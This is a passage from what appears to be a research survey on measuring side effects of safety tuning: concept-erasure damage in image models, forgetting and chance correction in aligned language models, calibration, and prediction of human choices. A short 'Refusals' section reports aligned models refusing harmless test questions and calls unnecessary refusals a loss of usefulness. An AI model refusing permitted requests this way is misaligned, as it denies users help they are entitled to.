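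The COCO scores usually change little. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports an FID of 21.3 before tuning, 21.7 after removing nudity, 22.2 after removing churches and 22.4 after removing Van Gogh's style. The CLIP score fell from 30.9 to between 30.0 and 30.5. With only 480 pictures, removing nudity seemed to improve the model, lowering FID from 115.3 to 109.0. This is another reason not to rely much on small changes in FID.

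Stable COCO scores are weak evidence because most of the captions have little to do with the removed concept, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out. If 1% of the captions mention something closely related to it, and the CLIP score for these captions falls from 31 to 21, the overall average falls by only 0.1, less than any of the changes in the previous paragraph. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compared several ways of removing objects and found that measures based on the CLIP score and FID were almost the same for all but one, so these measures hardly distinguished the methods.

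COCO scores sometimes get worse after a concept is removed, and *ActErase* (2026) suggests that this happens when COCO contains many things associated with that concept. A poor COCO score is therefore a useful warning, but a good one gives little information about the concepts most at risk.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested those concepts directly. They used 13 methods to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats or castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted it for related concepts, such as donkeys after removing horses, and for unrelated ones. They used a CLIP classifier to check what the pictures showed. Most methods kept more than 90% of the base model's accuracy on unrelated concepts, but none kept 90% on related ones. The most aggressive method, STEREO, kept 71% on unrelated concepts and only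 18% on related ones.

Removing a concept tended to do more damage when the concept and its neighbours produced similar activations inside the model. Wang and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of the concept's activations that lay close to a neighbour's, which was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts fell to 32% after STEREO removed castles and to 2% after it removed dogs. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how activations affect the model's pictures, the overlap sets a minimum amount of damage for any method that removes a concept thoroughly.

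However, some of this damage is intended. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "bear" include "grizzly". A model that can no longer draw dogs should not draw labradors either. The result for castles is better evidence of unintended damage, because palaces are not castles. In a test on FLUX with a milder method, accuracy on the neighbours of dogs, cats and castles fell to between 36% and 41%, while accuracy on unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. The link with overlap was also weaker for five further concepts, including snakes and cars. Averaged over four methods, accuracy on neighbours was 65% for the concept with the least overlap and only slightly lower, at 59%, for the one with the most.

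### Lost attributes and combinations

A model may still draw a single object well but fail when the prompt combines it with a colour, size or material. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE to test this. It combines each of 79 kinds of object from COCO with up to three attributes, as in "a small red wooden car". This gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt and checked what each one showed using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

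The table compares four methods that both studies tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The columns for neighbours and unrelated concepts come from Wang and colleagues and show accuracy as a percentage of the base model's. The other two columns come from Saha and colleagues and show percentages measured with CLIP.

| Model | Unrelated concepts | Neighbours | All concepts meant to stay, with attributes | Attribute on the wrong object |
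|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 | 92 | 35 |
| UCE | 99 | 89 | 67 | 52 |
| RECE | 94 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| ESD | 97 | 81 | 54 | 61 |
| AdvUnlearn | 99 | 72 | 55 | 60 |

AdvUnlearn kept 99% of the base model's accuracy on unrelated concepts in one study, but in the other its accuracy on things it should still have been able to draw fell from 92% to 55%. The added attributes are a likely reason for the difference, although the studies also used different concepts and checks. Saha and colleagues found more damage to concepts closer to the removed one, which is consistent with the results for neighbours. For example, removing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair, whichever method was used.

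The last column measures attribute leakage. Each prompt included the removed object with an attribute and another object without one, such as a wooden bench and a bird. A model with "bench" removed sometimes drew a wooden bird. The base model put the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the pictures, and the tuned models did so in 52–61%. A test that only checked for the other object would have counted many of these pictures as successes.

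### Choosing what to test after safety tuning

Wang and colleagues tested the removal of everyday objects, not harmful content, artistic styles or people's identities, so their results don't show how much damage removing harmful content does. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduced another benchmark of side effects, concludes more generally that existing removal methods fail to preserve the model's quality.

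*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a benchmark called HUB to test concepts related to the one removed. For an object, a person or a style, this means generating 1,000 pictures for each of the nine other concepts in the same category. Sexual content has no obvious group of acceptable related concepts, so HUB uses concepts whose names are close to it in CLIP's text feature space.

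That choice is convenient, but words that are close in CLIP's feature space are not necessarily the ones users would miss. When developers remove nudity from a model, a hospital might care about anatomical drawings, a museum about classical sculpture and a shop about swimwear. Someone has to choose such cases before the test and decide which ones the model should still be able to draw.

It also helps to report accuracy on related and general concepts separately, as *TILDE* (2026) does. After it removed Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy was 75% on related concepts and 84% on general ones. Interpreting this gap requires the base model's accuracy on the same prompts, because the related concepts may have been harder to draw from the start.

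## How can we tell whether an aligned language model has forgotten something?

Developers usually look for forgetting by comparing a language model's average benchmark score before and after training. An average can hide a large loss, because each newly correct answer offsets one that the model no longer gets right. If a model forgets ten facts about drug interactions during training and learns ten football results, its score on a general-knowledge test stays the same, even though it is now less useful to a pharmacist.

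Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found that losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on four benchmarks of science, common sense and simple arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

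### Counting answers one by one

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, which puts each question in one of four groups. The table shows a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and which does not correct any of its earlier mistakes.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
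|---|---|---|
| Right before | Retention: 70% | Forgetting: 10% |
| Wrong before | Backward transfer: 0% | Non-acquisition: 20% |

A model's accuracy before and after alignment doesn't show how many answers it has forgotten, because new training can also improve its answers to old questions, which is here called backward transfer. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the model could have forgotten the answers to 10% of the questions and gained none, or forgotten 30% and gained 20%.

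On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. A model can make a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times as often as they are right, so a model with accuracy $a$ owes a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its answers to luck. The correction multiplies this share before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards, and subtracts the product from the raw forgetting $F$:

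$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

In the example, each question has four options and the model got 20% wrong before training, which implies that it got another 6.7% right by luck. Multiplying that 6.7% by the 30% it got wrong afterwards gives a chance term of 2%, which reduces forgetting from 10% to a corrected 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for such a case, but their formula gives 8%. The chance term for backward transfer is the same. If the model had lost 12% of the answers and gained 2%, corrected forgetting would be 10% and corrected backward transfer would be zero, because luck alone would explain the gains.

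A model can't forget what it never knew, so Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling, the share of questions that the model really knew before training:

$$F_{\max}=\max\!\left(\frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

The ceiling in the example is 73.3%. Dividing 8% by 73.3% shows that the model has lost about 11% of what it knew.

Cho and colleagues use a simpler ratio, the number of lost answers divided by the number the model first got right. In the example, this is 10/80, or 12.5%. They call the remaining 87.5% Retention. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. It also becomes unstable when the model first got few questions right, so in one experiment they leave out any task with fewer than 200 initially correct answers.

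A model can lose many of its correct answers while its average accuracy falls only slightly. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of texts, its average accuracy on four other tasks fell by 3.0 points at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but it lost almost 18% of the answers it had originally got right. With a learning rate thirty times smaller, it lost only 3% of them and learned the new task slightly better, so learning the task did not require the larger loss.

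### When the correction for guessing fails

The correction assumes that a model guesses uniformly when it doesn't know an answer, and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

Partial knowledge violates the assumption of uniform guessing. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time. If it did this on every question it didn't know, wrong answers on 20% of the questions would imply lucky guesses on another 20%, and the model would know 60% of the answers instead of the 73.3% given by the formula. Firm misconceptions have the opposite effect, because a model that always picks the same wrong option makes no lucky guesses on that question and the formula subtracts too much.

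The two models' guesses are also probably not independent, because an aligned model starts from its base model's weights and may repeat the base model's guesses. If it does, fewer answers will change by luck than the formula predicts.

Even when both assumptions hold, the correction can be too small. It treats a lucky guess as no more likely to go wrong later than any other correct answer. But if the model still has to guess among four options, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose a model reliably answers 73.3% of the questions correctly, guesses the rest, and doesn't change between two tests. Its accuracy is 80% both times, and 5% of the answers go from right to wrong by luck (26.7% × ¼ × ¾). The formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points, so the unchanged model seems to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers.

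As with FID and recall, an evaluator can find the real baseline by testing the base model twice. Harmon and colleagues' results include a close substitute in INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that they believe training barely changed. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3%. That is less than independent guessing would produce, probably because models often repeat their answers, but it still shows that measured forgetting of 1 or 2% need not mean any loss.

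### Where models forget most

Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after further training. They divided 12 public benchmarks into almost 100 smaller tests and sorted these into nine subject groups. They call forgetting moderate when it affects 10–20% of all questions. The table gives corrected percentages for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

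| Training | Model afterwards | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1 Distill Llama | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
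| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much mixed data | OpenThinker3 | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Most of these losses are small as shares of all questions but larger as shares of what the model knew before. Llama 3.1 lost about a fifth of its earlier knowledge during instruction tuning, although its average score hardly changed. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of reasoning training on large amounts of data. A broad mixture of subjects seemed to help, while training on code alone did more damage.

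Larger models usually showed less forgetting. After instruction tuning, forgetting was 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The gap is wider when the loss is measured as a share of each model's earlier knowledge, about 17% compared with 9%, because the larger model started with far more knowledge.

Forgetting was greatest in the "Culture" and "Knowledge" subject groups, while mathematics and logic gained most. Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3% in Culture and gained only 3.9%. However, Culture contains just two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and Knowledge includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The results therefore don't show that models forget history or geography, which Harmon and colleagues put in a separate group, Liberal Arts. Llama 3.1 lost 7.6% there and gained 9.8%.

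The comparison also doesn't show which alignment method caused the loss, because developers often combine several methods in an instruction-tuned release. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied training methods separately in *CapTrack*, with models of up to 80 billion parameters. Instruction tuning changed the models most, while preference training changed them less and could restore some of what they had lost.

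Earlier studies often reported more forgetting. One found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap between continual learning research, which trains models on a sequence of tasks, and how developers actually produce their models. Their results with code support part of this explanation, since narrow data did more damage. But the studies also used different models, tests and prompts, and the choice of prompt alone can create or remove a large apparent loss.

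### Wrong prompts and unreadable answers

Pretrained models continue a text, while chat models expect a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. When Harmon and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Coder models the chat template, the models often answered with code, which sometimes contained the right answer, and they appeared to have forgotten a lot. A few-shot prompt, which includes a few solved examples, removed most of this apparent loss. The weights were the same in both tests, so the models must still have had the knowledge.

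For their main results, Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models solved examples and instruction-tuned models a direct question in the chat template. Each model worked in a familiar format, but the comparison changed both the prompt and the model. In the 2025 experiments, the pretrained models also answered MMLU questions without writing out their reasoning, while the tuned models reasoned first. Part of the gain from tuning could come from this extra reasoning, which could also have hidden some forgetting. Testing both models with both prompts would show how much of the change comes from the prompt and how much from the tuning.

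Solved examples are less suited to tests of honesty or safety, because they can show a model how to behave as well as how to format its answer. Harmon and colleagues leave these tests out when one of the two models is only pretrained. They suggest trying examples that show the format without revealing content.

A scoring program can also fail to recognise a correct answer. The default software in the study could miss a letter with an asterisk, extra punctuation or a trailing space, so Harmon and colleagues told the models exactly how to write the last line. But when the options were numbers, one family of reasoning models trained on code often gave the number instead of the letter. If option B is 15 and the model writes "15", a program that looks for "B" marks the answer wrong. In the version published at ICLR, Harmon and colleagues (2026) also use a language model to read the answers.

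The evaluator can check for extraction errors without running the aligned model again by having a person read the outputs that the program marked as lost. The evaluator can also skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each option, as Cho and colleagues do for multiple-choice questions. This removes extraction errors, but it also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

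### Refusals

Refusals are a particular problem after safety training. A program that looks only for the correct letter counts "I can't help with that" as a wrong answer. In the example at the start, suppose the ten lost answers out of a hundred are four wrong answers, three refusals and three correct numbers that the program couldn't read. Raw forgetting is still 10%, but at most 4% of the questions provide evidence that the model lost knowledge.

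Dropping the refused questions from the test would create a different error. If the aligned model refuses mostly difficult chemistry questions, the remaining questions are easier and its measured accuracy will be too high. It is better to count refusals as a separate outcome. To find out whether the model still knows the answers, the evaluator can then reword the refused questions to sound harmless, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options.

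Unnecessary refusals make a model less useful, but fixing them is different from restoring missing facts. *CapTrack* distinguishes such problems by measuring latent competence, default behaviours and compliance with protocols separately. Thede and colleagues found pronounced changes in default behaviours and robustness as well as in knowledge.

### Lost skill or an unlucky attempt

Comparing a single attempt before training with one after reveals little about forgetting if the model solves the problem only some of the time. A model with a 60% success rate at both stages will still succeed before training and fail afterward 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), which looks like forgetting. If its success rate falls to 50% after training, that figure rises only to 30%.

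Repeated sampling can distinguish a missing skill from a less reliable one. If the aligned model solves a problem it seemed to have forgotten how to solve in 20 of 64 attempts, it clearly retains the skill. If it fails all 64, its success rate is probably below 5%. Like pass@k, this method suits problems with open answers. It is less informative for four-option questions, because guessing alone would produce about 16 correct answers in 64.

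*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 reasoning models with the models they were trained from. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, so that random sampling would not affect the results. OpenR1-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, up from the earlier model's 42.5%, but the answers to 9.2% of all the problems went from right to wrong, which is more than a fifth of those the earlier model had answered correctly.

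### Answers that appear and vanish during training

Li and colleagues also trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves and tested eight checkpoints of each. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly at one or more checkpoints, and those it answered correctly at an earlier checkpoint but not at the last one. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter general model. The last row shows what a model would score by picking at random among four options.

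| Training and test | Right at the end | Right at any checkpoint | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, OlympiadBench | 39.7 | 58.7 | 19.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 73.8 | 89.6 | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, GPQA | 33.8 | 74.7 | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, OlympiadBench | 40.1 | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, MATH-500 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 16.8 |
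| Supervised fine-tuning, GPQA | 25.3 | 81.4 | 56.1 |
| Random guessing, four options | 25.0 | 90.0 | 65.0 |

The figures for GPQA, a four-option science test, look like the most dramatic forgetting but are the least informative. After fine-tuning, the model scored no better than chance, and a random guesser would appear to forget even more. Li and colleagues report that the share of lost answers ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, and the upper end of this range is the GPQA result. (Their abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but they are shares of all questions.)

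Guessing can't explain the losses on the mathematics tests as easily, because most of their questions require an open answer. But a tiny change in the weights can still turn a borderline success into a failure. If a problem behaved like a coin toss at every checkpoint, the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in eight checkpoints and would fail it at the end half the time. The forgetting score therefore rises with the number of checkpoints, even when the model's ability stays the same.

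A further experiment shows that ability did change on some problems. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread evenly over all eight. Spreading the answers raised the chance of at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on the easier AMC competition, and 4 on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain on AIME 2025 amounts to little more than one problem. If each problem's success rate had been the same at every checkpoint, spreading the answers would have made no difference.

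Developers who keep old checkpoints can use this method to get better answers. However, it doesn't show that the final model still has the skills it seems to have lost, because the correct answers may come only from the earlier checkpoints. Finding out requires testing the final model alone.

### Retraining without the lost answers

One test is to briefly retrain a copy of the aligned model on data that doesn't contain the answers it seems to have lost. If it then gives those answers, they must have survived in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) ran this test in a controlled experiment with biographies of invented people. The model learned one set of facts (Task 0) and then started on another (Task 1). Within 150 training steps, it seemed to have lost the first set.

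The researchers took checkpoints throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% at every checkpoint in the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of Task 1. Learning where one invented person was born can't teach a model where another was born, so the model must have kept the facts. The paper calls this kind of loss spurious forgetting and also reports it after safety alignment.

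With ordinary knowledge, it is harder to be sure that the retraining data don't reveal the answers. An evaluator could retrain the model on a harmless task, such as sorting film reviews, written in the same question format as the test. The evaluator would also need to retest the lost questions without retraining, to see how many answers return by luck, and to test the retrained model on questions that the base model also got wrong, to see how much retraining improves answers in general. If 60% of the lost answers return after retraining, and only 15% of the answers are correct in each comparison, most of the recovered answers were probably still in the model.

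The idea is much older than language models. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace it to psychologists' distinction between stored and accessible memories. They also cite experiments in which small neural networks recovered forgotten associations while learning unrelated ones, including those in the 1996 paper "Unicycling Helps Your French".

### How training can hide a fact without erasing it

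Palit and colleagues explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. Suppose the model scores possible hometowns for a person it learned about earlier, giving Boston 5, Paris 3 and Lima 2. New training on many people from Lima then adds 4 to Lima's score for everyone. The model now answers "Lima", but it still ranks Boston above Paris. Subtracting the shift that all the old facts share brings Boston back. If training had instead lowered Boston's own score below that of Paris, subtracting the shared shift wouldn't help.

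Palit and colleagues taught a small language model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with different sets of possible answers. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's set. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The new training data didn't include group A, so the recovery had to come from facts the model had kept. When they subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

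The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on ordinary text. Recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the kind of product partly predicts the manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping the model with the new facts and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

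These experiments trained small models on new facts instead of human preferences, so they don't show how often alignment hides knowledge in this way. They do show that the timing of a test matters, because a model tested during the collapse would appear to have forgotten far more than the same model tested a little later in training.

### Which test separates which explanation

The table lists a test for each explanation of a lost answer, roughly in order of cost.

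| Possible explanation | Test | Sign that it is right | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Test the base model twice | The base model "forgets" as much relative to itself | Too few questions to detect a small difference |
| Unreadable answer | Reread the same outputs | The answer was correct | The reader may be too generous with a vague answer |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately, then reword the question | The model answers the new version correctly | The new wording may give a hint |
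| Unsuitable prompt | Give both models both prompts, with solved examples | The answer returns with another prompt | Each extra prompt is another chance to guess |
| Less reliable skill | Draw many answers | The model is sometimes right, and more often than by chance | A correct answer may come from faulty reasoning |
| Hidden knowledge | Retrain briefly without the lost answers | Many more answers return than in the comparisons | The new data may reveal the answers |

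If an evaluator counted an answer as known whenever any prompt got it out of the model, lucky guesses would raise the score, as they do in pass@k when $k$ is large. The evaluator should therefore choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure forgetting on another.

Recovering an answer can show that the model kept it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that training erased it, because another prompt or retraining task might have worked. Even when an answer is recoverable, the result with the normal prompt matters, because a user who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer has still lost something.

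## Can an aligned model still express uncertainty and the spread of human views?

An accuracy score counts right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change if a model becomes as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. It also doesn't apply to questions on which people reasonably disagree, where a model can stop expressing some views without making a mistake. To detect these losses, evaluators compare the model's probabilities with how often it is right, or with how often people give each answer.

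### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. Evaluators can measure its confidence by the probability it assigns to an answer, the percentage it states when asked, or how often it repeats the answer over many attempts. These measures can give different results, so evaluators need to report which one they used.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

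$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a base model and its aligned version each answer 100 questions.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Base | 60% | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Aligned | 95% | 80 | 68 | 0.10 |
| Aligned | 70% | 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, but the ECE rises from 0 to $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.20=0.12$.

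A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its user can't tell which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the model that always reports 75%, and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

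The two measures detect different kinds of damage. If alignment inflates a model's confidence but keeps its answers in the same order of confidence, developers can rescale the confidence scores using questions with known answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu did this for one confidence signal and reduced its ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. Rescaling can't help if right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

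### Calibration before and after alignment

In a well-known early comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and that further training made the match much worse. Developers rarely publish this comparison now. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

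Newer evidence therefore comes from open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The table shows the results averaged over the six pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
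| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) remains without the chat template, so that part comes from the model's weights. The increase varies widely between models, with ECE rising by 0.05 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 0.36 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

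Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were in each of the four options. The tuned models gave an option 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence, depending on the method, when the conversation presented it as their own answer instead of the user's. The ECE for stated percentages was very high, at about 0.61 for tuned models with the chat template. This test partly measures how readily a model accepts a suggested answer, because three of the four options are always wrong and a model that states 90% for every option would score 0.65.

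In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better.

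Their explanation starts from the loss used in pretraining. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability. Pretraining should find such easy improvements, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. Training on rewards has a different optimum. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is right $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours always giving the likelier answer, which makes the model look 100% confident.

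Written reasoning can also worsen calibration in base models, which have not been aligned. When base models reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an aligned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of alignment with the effect of reasoning.

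### Errors made with near certainty

Overconfidence matters most when a system acts on any answer above a confidence threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and aligned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. The aligned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models.

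Part of that increase arises because aligned models are highly confident more often, including when they are right. The share of highly confident answers that are wrong is a fairer measure. By the paper's counts, it was 3–4% for the base models and 11–26% for the aligned ones. The exact figures are uncertain because accuracy falls after alignment in one of the paper's tables and rises in another, but the number of confident errors increases in both.

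Huang and colleagues also tested Tulu-3, the open model trained from Llama 3.1, at each stage of its training. The share of its highly confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% in the pretrained model to 8% after supervised fine-tuning, 12% after DPO and 13% after reinforcement learning.

Some of the damage seems avoidable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes further fine-tuning that improves calibration while keeping the gains from alignment. Huang and colleagues instead changed DPO to limit how far it separates preferred from rejected answers. Their version made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one pass.

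### When every sample gives the same answer

Semantic entropy is a common way to detect doubtful answers. The evaluator samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and ten with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. Questions where all the answers agree therefore get the same score whether the answers are right or wrong, so the AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5.

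Liu measured how often this happens with the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten sampled answers form one group. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, an aligned model explained all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. The aligned Qwen3-14B had a single-cluster rate of 40% on all 790 TruthfulQA questions. The rates given earlier, 28.5% for the aligned model and 1.0% for the base model, come from the 200 questions that both answered. On those questions, alignment reduced the average number of groups from 9.3 to 3.6.

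Token entropy still detects some errors. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a single answer, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between samples. On the single-cluster questions its AUROC was 0.603, a weak signal, perhaps because the model can spread its probability over different wordings of the same answer. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, token entropy reached 0.724, but answer length alone did better, at 0.849.

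Other models had much lower single-cluster rates, at 5.5% for an aligned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The rate rose from 0% to 4.0% as Zephyr was trained from Mistral-7B, and from 0% to 0.5% during Tulu-3's training. Alignment therefore doesn't always make a model collapse to a single answer. But varied samples don't guarantee good calibration, since Tulu-3 became steadily more overconfident in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Those tests asked for short names, while Liu collected sentence-length answers, which may explain part of the contrast.

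The rate also depends heavily on how the evaluator measures it. Liu's main experiments limit answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 32% to 8%. The 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct comes from grouping answers by overlap in wording. When an encoder was used to group answers of up to 200 tokens, the same model's rate was 61.5% at a similarity threshold of 0.80, 33.5% at 0.85 and 14.0% at 0.90. Elsewhere the paper reports the rate rising from 60% to 92% as the threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.90. That can't be right for a fixed set of answers, because a stricter threshold can only split groups. The comparisons between base and aligned models are more reliable, since they use the same grouping method and length limit for both.

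### Predicting what people do

A model's samples can also differ because people differ. A model trained on human writing should give some probability to each thing people might say or do, but alignment may shift that probability towards behaviour annotators approve of.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of base and aligned models and 10,050 decisions by real people in multi-round games. They gave each model the rules and history of a game, then compared the probability it assigned to a choice, such as accepting an offer, with what the person did. Within each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions won. They excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on the allowed choices or both predicted poorly. They then repeated the test on one-round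 games and on choices between two lotteries.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games, 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, and they kept a lead of about five to one when both models received the same prompt format. The aligned models did better in the one-round games and the lotteries. They also won most comparisons in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, before the players had any history with each other. From the second round on, the base models won 169 of 182 comparisons.

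Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict how people ought to act. In a one-round game, many people do choose roughly the Nash equilibrium, the theoretical solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Over several rounds, they bluff, retaliate and return favours. The aligned models' predictions for one-round games were indeed closer to the equilibrium. General damage from training can't easily explain these results, because it should have made the aligned models' predictions worse in all the games. Familiarity might explain some of them, since one-round games are standard textbook examples.

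The number of wins does not show how large the differences were. Among the largest models, the median advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated two-choice games. The comparisons are also not independent, because 97 of the 235 come from the Qwen family.

### Comparing a model with a survey

For opinions, evaluators can compare a model's answers with survey responses. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues assembled 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys for this purpose. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies public opinion in Asia, weights respondents to better represent the population. The model's distribution comes from the probabilities it assigns to the options, from repeated samples, or from the percentages it states when asked to estimate the survey result.

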